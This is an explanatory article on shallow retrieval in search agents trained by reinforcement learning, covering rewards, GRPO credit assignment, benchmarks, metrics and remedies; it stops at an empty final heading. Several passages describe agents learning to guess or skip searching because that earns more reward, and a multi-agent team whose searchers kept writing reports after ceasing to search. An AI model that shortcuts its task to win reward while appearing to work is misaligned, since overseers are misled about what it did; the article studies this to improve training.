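# Shallow retrieval in search agents trained by reinforcement learning

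## How a search agent is trained

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing search queries, reading the results, and searching again until it settles on an answer. Without search, a model can draw only on its parametric memory, the facts that earlier training left in its weights, which may be missing, wrong or out of date. Since early 2025, developers have usually built search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question, a rule scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In most systems the score depends only on the final answer, and sometimes on the output's format, but not on the searches. Agents trained this way can develop shallow retrieval, in which their searches are too few, redundant or too superficial to gather the evidence a question needs. Researchers have proposed many remedies,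 but in some controlled studies this simple scoring works just as well.

### A question that takes two searches

The question "In which city did the physicist who won the Nobel Prize for explaining the photoelectric effect study?" requires two linked facts. The physicist is Albert Einstein, and Einstein studied in Zurich. Each linked fact is a hop, so this is a two-hop question, the simplest kind of multi-hop question. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "bridge entity" for the person, place or thing that connects the hops, which here is Einstein.

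Einstein's name appears nowhere in the question. To find out where he studied, an agent has to search for something like "Albert Einstein education", and it cannot write that query until the first search has turned up the name. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, give this as the reason why older retrieve-then-read systems, which make a single query out of the question itself, fall short on questions of this kind. Such a query would probably return passages about the photoelectric effect and the Nobel Prize. A passage about Einstein's student years need not mention either. (A model may of course already know who explained the photoelectric effect, in which case it can skip the first search. The argument assumes that it does not.)

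For other multi-hop questions, the agent can write both queries at once. A question about whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, for example, already contains both names. When Yang and colleagues classified 100 of their questions by hand, 42 required the reader to find a bridge entity before attempting the second hop.

### One rollout, token by token

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the final answer or the cut-off. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. Its prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it receives new information, and to put any query between search tags and its final answer between answer tags. The prompt allows any number of searches.

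On the Einstein question, the model might first write that it needs the physicist's name. It then writes the query "Nobel Prize photoelectric effect physicist" between search tags. When the model writes the closing tag, the software around it halts generation, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text, between their own tags. The model then continues from the question, its own reasoning and the pasted passages, one of which names Einstein. It writes another line of reasoning and a second query, "Albert Einstein university education", and the software pastes in three more passages. One of them mentions the polytechnic in Zurich. The model writes "Zurich" between answer tags, and the rollout ends.

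A search step consists of a query, the reasoning before it and the results after it, so this rollout has two steps. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink. Jin and colleagues cap each rollout at four actions.

By the end of a rollout, much of the text comes from Wikipedia rather than the model. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of tokens, and if it treated the retrieved passages like the rest of the text, a correct answer would push the model towards reproducing encyclopedia text that it did not generate. The usual recipes therefore mask the retrieved tokens, which keeps them in the context for the model to read but leaves them out of the training loss (the quantity that training minimises). Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways.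 Averaged over seven benchmarks, it answered 43.1% of questions correctly with masking and 34.3% without. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30.3% and 26.2%.

### Scoring the answer

Once the rollout is over, a short program compares the agent's answer *a* with the reference answer *y* in the dataset. It first normalises both, which removes differences of capitalisation, punctuation and articles. The strictest score is exact match:

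EM(a, y) = 1 if a and y are identical after normalisation, otherwise 0

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1(a, y) = 2 × (words in common) / (words in a + words in y)

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the agent produced). If a dataset lists several acceptable answers, the highest score is used. For example, if the reference is "Zurich", an agent that answers "Zurich, Switzerland" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.67 on token F1 but 0 on exact match. An agent that answers "Bern" scores 0 on both metrics.

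A format reward pays for the required tags, whatever stands between them:

R_format = b if the rollout uses the tags correctly, otherwise c

The designer picks the constants *b* and *c*, and also how to combine the result with the answer score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, use the format check only to separate one failure from another:

r = F1, if F1 is above 0
r = 0.1, if F1 is 0 and the format is correct
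r = 0, if F1 is 0 and the format is wrong

The 0.1 is a floor and not a bonus. An answer with an F1 of 0.67 earns 0.67, not 0.77.

Exact match and token F1 are final-answer rewards, which give each rollout a single score based only on its answer. An agent that answers "Zurich" after two careful searches therefore gets the same score as one that guesses "Zurich" without searching.

### From score to update

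The most common way to turn these scores into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G rollouts for the same question, often five, and judges each against the others. The advantage of rollout *i*, the number that decides whether its tokens become more or less probable, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the rollout's reward and std is the standard deviation within the group. Say that two of five attempts at the Einstein question end in "Zurich" and three do not, and that the reward is exact match. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. That single number applies to every token the model wrote in the rollout, queries and reasoning included.

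The GRPO objective raises the probability of tokens in above-average rollouts and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones, while two mechanisms discourage large changes. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%, since the model sampled the rollout. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference copy, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

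Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the eventual reward from each point in a rollout. It then uses those predictions as the baseline for computing each token's advantage. GRPO drops the critic, which is typically as large as the model, and uses the group's average score as the baseline instead.

### The benchmarks and the corpus

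This research repeatedly uses four sets of multi-hop questions. One is HotpotQA, which has about 113,000 two-hop questions that crowd workers wrote after reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question comes with its two gold documents, the paragraphs annotated as containing the evidence. Although the questions are labeled two-hop, Yang and colleagues themselves marked 18,089 of the training questions as mostly single-hop.

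*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated from templates and a database of facts. Most questions have two gold paragraphs. The "bridge-comparison" questions have four. For example, to decide whether *La La Land* or *Tenet* has the older director, an agent needs the name of each film's director and then each director's birth date.

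MuSiQue is the hardest of the four. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built it by chaining single-hop questions into about 25,000 longer ones with two to four hops. One of them asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. It identifies the city only as the place where a woman's mother died, and the woman only as the person who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The woman is Marie Antoinette, her mother Maria Theresa died in Vienna, and Napoleon occupied Vienna in 1805.

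Trivedi and colleagues were worried about shortcuts. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it completes a chain of k hops with probability at most p^k. A model that jumps straight to the last hop succeeds with some probability r, which does not shrink as the chain grows. To keep r low, they blanked out the bridge entity in the later sub-question of each pair and dropped the pair if a strong model could still answer that sub-question. Long chains are still a minority. *ConRAG* (2026) counts 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions in the validation set.

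Bamboogle has 125 two-hop questions, all written by hand. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), the writers combined two unrelated facts from one Wikipedia article into a question, such as "Which rocket launched the first probe to approach Uranus?", and kept it only if an internet search engine did not display the right answer. Each question is worth 0.8 points, so small differences in score mean little.

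In most of these experiments, the search engine searches a copy of English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) split that copy into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with the article's title in front. A retriever, often a model called E5, converts queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's.

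### The recipes of early 2025

Search-R1 has the simplest reward of the three recipes that set the pattern, using only exact match. Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because their models already followed the tag format. They trained openly available Qwen2.5 models on HotpotQA and a set of single-hop questions, with PPO as the default algorithm. GRPO learned faster in their tests, but its reward collapsed after many steps. They preferred PPO, but final accuracy did not clearly favor either algorithm. In four comparisons on 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, GRPO finished about one point ahead in three, and PPO finished eight points ahead in the fourth.

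ReSearch uses GRPO and token F1 with the 0.1 floor, and trains on MuSiQue alone. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits training into two stages. The first, shorter stage rewards the agent for searching at all and for using the correct format. The second rewards token F1 and subtracts 2 for broken format. *R1-Searcher* uses Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, has no critic, and a 2019 copy of Wikipedia.

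The table gives exact-match percentages for 7-billion-parameter models. The one-search column shows Jin and colleagues' baseline, in which the model reads the results of a single query and then answers.

| Benchmark | Hops | Test questions | One search | Search-R1 | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 7,405 | 29.9 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2 to 4 | 12,576 | 23.5 | 38.2 | 47.6 |
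| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 2,417 | 5.8 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| Bamboogle | 2 | 125 | 20.8 | 43.2 | 42.4 |

The last two columns of the table are not a controlled comparison of exact match and token F1, because the two teams used different training questions and algorithms, and ReSearch retrieves five passages per query while Search-R1 retrieves three. The table does support both teams' conclusion that a reward on the outcome alone is enough to teach a model to search in several steps, without demonstrations to copy. Song and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and also found that reinforcement learning worked better than training on worked examples. When asked for the date the last king from the House of Hanover died, their model trained on examples relied on memory to identify the king as George III, then searched for the date of his death. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched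 for who the king was, and found William IV.

Success was not uniform. The 3-billion-parameter base model in Search-R1 reached 4.9% on MuSiQue, against 4.7% for a single search.

Jin and colleagues also reported that their model searched more often as training went on, and Chen and colleagues saw searches per rollout grow steadily at both of their model sizes. But searches can fall during training. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model of only 0.8 billion parameters that searched far too much at first, and over 60% of its first rollouts hit the length limit. In their longest run with a plain token-F1 reward, searches fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question while average exact match rose from 9.2% to 35.2%.

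A higher search count also doesn't mean that the extra searches found anything. In one rollout that Jin and colleagues print, the agent answers a two-hop question about the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The first search found Britney Spears, and the second found the full answer, McComb, Mississippi. The agent then ran a third search for the location of McComb, Mississippi. Jin and colleagues interpret this as self-verification, but it could equally be over-search, a query for something the agent had already found.

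Later systems have mostly kept the same kind of reward. *ARBOR* (2026) describes answer correctness or F1 with format penalties as the dominant choice, and *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems learn from a single right-or-wrong reward at the end of each rollout.

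## What shallow retrieval looks like and how it is measured

Shallow retrieval takes several forms, and one rollout can combine them. The simplest is to answer without searching. On the Einstein question, the agent might immediately write "Bern" between answer tags. Einstein worked in Bern as a patent clerk, so the model has recalled a fact about him that doesn't answer the question.

An agent can also stop after one hop. Its first search finds Einstein's name and a passage about his years as a professor in Berlin, and it answers "Berlin" without looking up his education. *MetaRAG* (2026) calls this kind of error under-search and uses a language model to detect it. The model is given the question, the evidence, the agent's reasoning, its answer and the reference answer, and judges whether the agent answered too soon. *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers that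 cite one another, uses a more mechanical test. When a question needs two papers and the agent doesn't reach both, the benchmark records what the agent did after reaching the first.

Training can teach an agent to stop searching too early. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter base model trained with IGPO, a method that rewards individual search steps, averaged 1.00 searches per question and scored 6.90% exact match on MuSiQue. The same model trained with the Search-R1 recipe averaged 1.99 searches and scored 25.20%. On PopQA, which contains single-hop questions, the IGPO-trained model scored slightly higher, at 43.27% against 41.25%. Shallow retrieval can therefore arise even when training rewards more than the final answer, and it does little harm where one search is enough.

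An agent can also waste a search by repeating a query. For example, it sends "Nobel Prize photoelectric effect physicist", reads three passages, and sends the same words again. The corpus and the retriever have not changed, so the same three passages come back. Search-R1 caps each rollout at four actions, so each repeat uses a quarter of them.

A malformed query brings back nothing useful. The agent either garbles the closing tag, so the software finds no query to run, or puts only a blank space between the tags. Malformed queries can also look like repeats in the logs. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six agents on 830 hard questions. Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the six, seemed to repeat itself on 4.8% of its moves. The agent had often packed its queries into a list, which the test software rejected. Without the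 rejected calls, the repeat rate was 1.5%.

### Over-search, the opposite fault

Over-search includes looking up what the agent already knows from memory, as well as what it has already found, like the location of McComb, Mississippi. An agent can over-search in some steps and under-search in others. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the 7-billion-parameter versions of R1-Searcher and Search-R1 on the four multi-hop benchmarks and split their output into steps. For each step with a search, it had the model try to answer its own query using only its memory and the text so far. R1-Searcher could do this in 20.2% of its search steps and Search-R1 in 27.7%. In the steps without a search, R1-Searcher wrote wrong information 63% of the time and Search-R1 34% of the time. The paper counts these errors as under-search.

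Both rates are rough. An error in a step without a search may come from misreading a passage the agent has already retrieved, which another search might not fix. A model that answers a query correctly from memory may have had no way to determine that its answer was correct, in which case searching was reasonable.

### Faults in agents trained on exact match alone

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, counted three of these faults in agents trained only on an exact match reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, closely following the Search-R1 recipe, and tested them on the four multi-hop benchmarks and three single-hop ones. They classed a rollout as deficient if it contained no search, repeated a query exactly, or included at least one invalid search.

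By this definition, 23.36% of the 3-billion-parameter agent's rollouts were deficient. Wang and colleagues' other figures imply a rate of about 11% for the larger agent. Deficient rollouts were much less likely to retrieve a passage that contained the answer and much less likely to give the answer.

| Agent | Measure | Deficient rollouts | Other rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Answer text retrieved (%) | 43.23 | 64.48 |
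| 3B | Exact match (%) | 19.78 | 52.04 |
| 7B | Answer text retrieved (%) | 37.43 | 67.92 |
| 7B | Exact match (%) | 17.4 | 56.90 |

The exact-match figures are inconsistent, so they warrant some caution. If 23.36% of rollouts score 19.78% and the rest score 52.04%, the 3-billion-parameter agent should score about 44.5% overall, but Wang and colleagues report 36.0%. The retrieval figures are consistent with their reported overall figure of 59.5%.

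It is also unclear how much of the gap the faults cause. Part of the retrieval gap exists by definition, since a rollout with no search cannot retrieve anything. Hard questions probably account for some of the rest. An agent that can't find what it needs is more likely to repeat a query and to answer wrongly, so the repeated query may be a symptom of the question's difficulty. The analysis also doesn't include the models before training, so it cannot show which faults the exact-match reward produced and which it only failed to remove.

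The three faults also leave out most of the failures. Of the rollouts that never retrieved the answer, only 33.3% had one of the faults at 3 billion parameters and 19.58% at 7 billion. Wang and colleagues label the remaining rollouts "effective search", but they note that this only means the rollouts had none of the listed faults. The label would apply to the agent that stops at Berlin after one well-formed query, and to an agent that rewords the same useless query three times. The 23.36% therefore includes only faults that are easy to detect, and shallow retrieval could be a good deal more common.

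### An agent that stopped searching

During training, agents can also come to skip the search altogether. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents in which a single 4-billion-parameter model plays every role. A leader divides the question into subtasks, searchers look things up and write reports, and an answerer turns the reports into a final answer. In one variant, the searchers learned only from whether the team's final answer was an exact match. They tested this variant every 100 training steps on the same 1,000 questions.

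| Training step | No search (%) | Reached an answer (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 27.0 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 30.9 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 26.0 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 21.8 |
| 500 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 19.2 |

Between steps 300 and 400, the share of rollouts without any search rose from 0.5% to 100%, but the searchers kept writing reports. In the final test, Sun and colleagues recorded no searches in 20,000 rollouts, although 99.51% of them contained subtasks and reports.

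Exact match fell by only 4.2 points over the same hundred steps, even though the system had just lost its search engine, because more rollouts reached an answer, which offset much of the fall in accuracy among those that did. At step 300, half the rollouts reached an answer, and about 52% of those were correct. At step 400, nearly all of them reached an answer, and about 22% were correct.

Sun and colleagues conclude that final-answer rewards did not sustain retrieval in this configuration, but add that the experiment does not isolate the contribution of each training choice. Several of these choices could matter. For example, all the roles share one set of weights, so an update to the answerer also changes the searchers. The leader also received a small bonus for steps in which a searcher searched, but this did not prevent the collapse.

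Other results from Sun and colleagues suggest that the collapse was not inevitable. A simpler team, with one searcher and one answerer, was also rewarded mostly for exact match, plus a small bonus for searching. After training, it still averaged 2.86 searches per question and scored 36.07% across seven benchmarks, compared with 17.78% for the collapsed team. Their software records a search only if the tags are complete and the query is not empty, so the count alone cannot show whether an agent had stopped trying to search or every query it wrote was malformed.

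### Searches per question

The number of searches per question is the easiest measure to collect, but it means little without the number of hops each question requires. In *IG-Search* (2026), the trained agent averaged 1.3 searches on single-hop benchmarks and 2.4 on multi-hop ones, while a comparison agent, AutoRefine, averaged 2.0 and 2.3. If both kinds of question had equal weight, the trained agent would average about 1.9 searches and AutoRefine about 2.2. The trained agent would therefore look shallower, even though it searches slightly more on multi-hop questions, which need more searches.

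A high search count can also be a sign of trouble. Among Liu and Zhu's six agents, GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, with 74.1% of answers correct and a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, got 38.0% with a median of 33. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it held when they compared agents on the same question. Where the agents disagreed, the ones with the right answer had made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu and Zhu think agents search for a long time largely because they are failing, which seems right to me based on these numbers.

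Long rollouts do not always fail, however. When Jayadas and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of their small agent, searching more was associated with higher exact match in seven of nine training runs.

Unfinished rollouts also distort the count. Jayadas and colleagues found that exact match on the four multi-hop benchmarks was highest among rollouts with two searches and lower among those with fewer or more. The comparison excludes rollouts that ended without an answer and scored zero, which made up 5.0% to 22.8% of the total, depending on the reward.

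### Retrieval recall

Retrieval recall comes closer to what matters, which is whether the agent found the evidence. One version counts gold documents:

recall = (gold documents retrieved) / (gold documents for the question)

If the Einstein question has two gold documents, one naming the physicist and one describing his education, an agent that stops after the first hop has a recall of 1/2. Wang and colleagues use the other version, which scores a rollout 1 if the answer text appears anywhere in the results and 0 otherwise.

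Each version miscounts some cases. Einstein later taught in Zurich, so the text check could count a passage about his career as a success even if it didn't say where he studied. Counting gold documents avoids this, but penalises an agent that finds the same fact on a page nobody annotated. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent from Databricks, a data company, that sometimes answered correctly without retrieving any gold documents. Inspection showed that it had found the answer in relevant documents outside the annotated set.

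Recall correlates with accuracy far better than effort does. Liu and Zhu identified 366 questions on which some agents retrieved gold evidence and others did not. The agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Models can rarely answer these questions from memory, so the gap would probably be smaller on HotpotQA.

An agent can have high recall without using what it found. All six agents had higher average recall than accuracy, by 4.6 to 14.0 points. Liu and Zhu therefore divide wrong answers into retrieval gaps, where the agent retrieved no gold document, and utilization gaps, where it retrieved at least one. For five of the agents, retrieval gaps made up between just over half and nearly two thirds of the errors. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, utilization gaps were slightly more common.

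### Overlap with earlier results

Checking for identical queries misses reworded repeats. Liu and Zhu use a looser test, which divides the number of distinct words two consecutive queries share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and counts the second query as a repeat if the result is at least 0.85. If an agent searches for "Nobel Prize photoelectric effect physicist" and then "photoelectric effect physicist Nobel Prize winner", the queries share five of six distinct words and score 0.83, so even this test misses the repeat.

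Comparing the results instead of the queries can reveal redundant searches even when the agent words them differently. If the second query returns the same three passages as the first, it was redundant. Some overlap is harmless, though. A search for Einstein's education might return one passage the agent has already read and two that it needs.

Search results can be new without being useful. Liu and Zhu checked whether each search returned any evidence, meaning relevant documents, and whether any of it was new. Depending on the agent, 6% to 23% of searches returned new evidence, 20% to 29% returned evidence but none that was new, and 50% to 70% returned no evidence. Many searches in the last group may have returned documents the agent had never seen, which would register as progress on a simple overlap score.

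### Accuracy with and without the tool

Another approach is to run the same model on the same questions with and without the search engine. If the model gives the same answer both times, that question is little help in judging its searching. Searching probably helped if the model is right only with the search engine, and probably hurt if it is right only without it.

*NoteVQA* (2026) applied this test to 252 real-life questions from online communities, using a large Qwen3.5 model. The model averaged 6.91 searches on questions where search helped and 7.11 where it hurt, so the number of searches indicated almost nothing about whether searching helped.

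The comparison uses whole rollouts, so it cannot show which search changed the result. With one run of each kind, some answers will also differ by chance. The comparison can also make a shallow agent look better than it is, because a single search that happens to find the answer counts as much as a thorough investigation.

### When the answer first appears

A rollout divides into two parts at the step where the search results first contain the answer or a gold document. An agent that answers before that step is relying on memory or guessing, while one that keeps searching long after it may be over-searching.

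In Liu and Zhu's experiment, agents tended to find useful evidence early or not at all. GLM 5.1 found a gold document within five searches in 51.9% of its rollouts, and Tongyi DeepResearch did so in 28.8%. After 25 searches, every agent's share of rollouts with a gold document was within 10 percentage points of its final value. Yet rollouts with wrong answers were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those with correct ones.

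Some searches after this point are still useful. If "Zurich" first appears in a passage about Einstein's teaching, the agent still needs another search to learn where he studied. The measure is more reliable when it starts once the agent has retrieved every gold document, but gaps in the annotation then affect it.

### Fewer searches, for better and worse

Reinforcement learning can make an agent search less and answer more accurately. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tongyi DeepResearch as a medical search agent, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require long searches, the reinforcement learning stage reduced the average number of tool calls from 40.03 to 37.12 and raised accuracy by 1.56 points. On the Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, calls fell from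 28.09 to 24.01 and accuracy rose by 2.19 points.

Tool calls here include opening web pages as well as searching. The averages cover only correctly answered questions, so they don't show whether the agent also became quicker on the questions it got wrong. Part of the gain may come from finishing more often, since the share of questions the agent completed within its limits rose by about five percentage points on both sets.

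KARL shows in more detail where the savings come from. Databricks compared the original model with versions after one and two rounds of reinforcement learning, on 87 questions for which all three found every gold document in both attempts. Accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then 71%. Most searches came after the agent already had all the evidence, and training cut these sharply. In rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, the original model made an average of 134.0 such searches, and the final version made 56.5. On a larger set of questions, the trained agent retrieved 37% more distinct documents over the same number of searches.

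KARL sometimes stopped too soon. On one question that required arithmetic on sports statistics, it had already retrieved the numbers but kept looking for a page that stated the total, and gave up after 13 queries without an answer. On another question, with five conditions, it answered after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in a second, without confirming the last condition either time.

Databricks sorted rollouts by type of behaviour and found that the category "Giving Up Early" had grown after training. Its researchers suggest that the model may have learned a spurious link between short rollouts and correct answers. A model could easily learn this link from a final-answer reward, because an agent that finds the evidence quickly tends to have a short rollout and a correct answer.

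## Why one score per rollout teaches search poorly

Learning from a final-answer reward requires credit assignment, which means working out which steps of a rollout caused its success or failure. GRPO doesn't do this, because it gives every step in a rollout the same advantage. This can discourage searching, since a full search can earn a lower average reward than a guess, and a good query in a failed rollout gets the same penalty as a bad one.

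### When a guess earns more than a search

Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An agent faces three-hop questions, and each hop succeeds with probability 0.4, provided the earlier hops succeeded. A full search reaches the right answer with probability

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4% of the time. A group of five full searches contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.936^5, or about 28%. The agent can also skip the search and answer from memory, which is right 15% of the time. Under an exact-match reward, a full search is therefore worth 0.064 on average and a guess 0.15.

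Suppose the agent searches in 80% of rollouts and guesses in the rest. If searching earns an average reward of 0.064 and guessing earns 0.15, the overall average is 0.8 × 0.064 + 0.2 × 0.15, or about 0.081. Guesses score above that on average and searches below it, so GRPO makes guessing more likely. Searching would score higher than guessing if each of the three hops succeeded 54% of the time, since 0.54^3 is about 0.157. But the agent has to practise searching to reach that rate, and each update makes it search less often.

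By the same arithmetic, stopping partway can also give a higher expected reward. Once the agent has completed the first hop, it has a 16% chance of completing both remaining hops. If knowing the first fact raises the accuracy of its guess from 15% to 20%, it does better on average by answering immediately.

The example assumes that a failed search always ends in a wrong answer. If the agent noticed the failure and fell back on its guess, it would be right about 20.4% of the time (0.064 + 0.936 × 0.15), and searching would beat guessing. Guessing earns more reward on average only if the agent can't tell when a search has failed, or gives up a correct guess after reading misleading passages. With only two hops, a full search succeeds 16% of the time and narrowly beats the guess even without a fallback.

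### One success among five rollouts

Now suppose that five rollouts on the Einstein question go as follows. These are invented too, and the reward is exact match.

| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searched for solar panels, then found Einstein, then found Zurich | 1 | +2 |
| B | Found Einstein, read about his post in Berlin, answered "Berlin" | 0 | −0.5 |
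| C | Found Einstein, repeated the query, answered "Bern" | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | Found Einstein, garbled the next query, answered "Munich" | 0 | −0.5 |
| E | Answered "Bern" without searching | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.2 and the population standard deviation is 0.4. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2, and each failure gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5.

The solar panel query found nothing useful, but training makes it more likely, with an advantage of +2, because rollout A went on to succeed. The query that found Einstein was right, but training makes it less likely in B, C and D. It also appears in A, so its total credit is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = +0.5, a quarter of what the useless query gets. Rollout E gets the same penalty as rollout B, even though B had completed the first hop. If all five rollouts had opened with the same correct query, word for word, its credit would have been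 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.

Many of these errors within a single group average out over many groups. In the three-hop example, a search with a correct first hop succeeds 16% of the time, while one with a failed first hop never does, so on average the final-answer reward favors correct first queries. The signal is weak, though, because 84% of searches that start correctly still end in a wrong answer. The agent therefore needs many rollouts to learn that the start was good.

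A group whose five rewards are all equal contributes nothing to training, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. In the three-hop example, about 72% of groups of full searches contain only failures, compared with 44% of groups of guesses. Guessing therefore also gives the agent something to learn from more often. Partial credit makes ties rarer, and Jayadas and colleagues compared several partial-credit rewards on their small agent.

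### How often training penalises correct steps

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated how often GRPO penalises good steps. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with five rollouts per question and a token-F1 reward that is zero if the format is wrong.

Nobody had labelled the individual steps as right or wrong, so correctness was estimated using "silver documents", the passages retrieved by any correct rollout for the same question. A penalised search step counted as likely correct if all the passages it retrieved were silver. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalised search steps in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were likely correct. The share was higher in early rounds of searching, which makes sense because an early search is followed by more steps that can go wrong.

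The substitute is reasonable but rough. Wu and colleagues manually judged 100 steps with only silver passages and found 89% of them helpful. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated 83% of such steps helpful, but also 17% of the steps with no silver passages, so the measure misses some good steps. If no rollout in a group is correct, there are no silver documents, so none of the group's steps can count as correct. This happened in 25% to 30% of groups during most of training.

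### Softening the penalties

Their method, CalibAdv, uses the same substitute to reduce the penalties. For each search step it computes

c = (silver passages retrieved) / (passages retrieved)

and multiplies a negative advantage by 1 − c. A step with an advantage of −0.5 and two silver passages out of three ends up at about −0.17. If all three are silver, the penalty disappears. A step gets no relief if its reasoning closely resembles that of an earlier step, or if more than one of its passages had already turned up. Without this rule, the agent could escape penalties by repeating a good query.

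CalibAdv leaves positive advantages on search steps alone. The solar panel query in rollout A would still get its full +2.

Two further changes are meant to stop training from collapsing into gibberish, a common problem with GRPO. One puts the marker that opens the model's reasoning in the prompt, so training no longer adjusts it. The other scales up the positive advantages on final answers until their total matches that of the negative ones. Wu and colleagues added the changes one at a time to the 7-billion-parameter model and measured average token F1 over seven benchmarks.

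| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 49.15 |
| With the reasoning marker supplied | 52.63 |
| With softened penalties as well | 56.25 |
| With rebalanced answer steps as well | 56.70 |

The overall gain of 7.55 points reflects both better credit assignment and longer training. Plain GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205, so its score comes from a checkpoint saved before then, while the full method trained to the end. The 3.62-point gain from softening penalties is more informative, because the version without softening also completed all 205 steps.

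Only part of that gain comes from knowing which steps were good. In another run, Wu and colleagues halved every negative advantage on search steps, and the model still reached 55.1, about 1.6 points less than with the step-by-step estimate.

Softening the penalties also increased the number of valid searches per rollout, which matters more for shallow retrieval. This is experimental evidence that penalties on search steps were limiting searches, at least in this model. The full method also helped the two smaller models, by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 6.6 for Llama 3.2.

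### Lazy likelihood displacement

Penalizing failed rollouts can also keep successful ones from becoming more likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect as lazy likelihood displacement, in which the probability of a correct rollout stagnates or falls even though training is supposed to raise it.

In two published rollouts, a search agent was asked who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, Australia's rugby league competition. Both rollouts made nearly the same query and got nearly the same passages, but one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland". Exact match gives the full name 1 and the shortened name 0, so GRPO raises the probability of the first rollout's query and lowers that of the second's. A language model represents such similar texts in similar ways, so lowering the probability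 of one query tends to lower that of the other.

The theorem shows that the effect is worse when correct and incorrect rollouts have similar internal representations and when the model assigns low probability to the incorrect ones. The second condition matters because unlikely tokens produce larger updates than likely ones. When a rollout containing such tokens fails, the negative update can outweigh the positive update from a success.

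Search agents often meet the similarity condition. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a set of single-hop questions, and looked at the first query in each failed rollout. They counted the query as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout. The share of correct first queries rose during training and reached about 60% by step 140, so most failed rollouts had by then started with a sound search. Because the questions were single-hop, the result also shows that the problem can occur without long chains of hops.

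To test how GRPO updates affect correct rollouts, researchers took a model at various points in training, sampled eight rollouts per question, and kept the questions with both successes and failures. They then applied a single GRPO update for each question separately and measured how the log-probability of its correct rollouts changed. Between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered that log-probability for more than half of the questions.

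Over a whole training run, the probability of correct rollouts went through three phases. It first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120 it fell slowly, but the reward still rose and so gave little sign of the decline. After that it fell sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed. The decline reinforces itself because lower probabilities lead to larger updates from failed rollouts, which lower the probabilities further.

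The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever an update makes a rollout with a non-negative advantage less likely. For each token, let

d = ln(old probability) − ln(new probability)

so that d is positive if the token has become less likely. The method adds up d over each action, meaning one stretch of reasoning with its query or answer. If the sum is positive, it penalises the tokens in that action whose probability fell. Otherwise it leaves the action alone. The resulting penalty enters the training loss with a weight of 0.2 in most runs.

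### Whether stable training is enough

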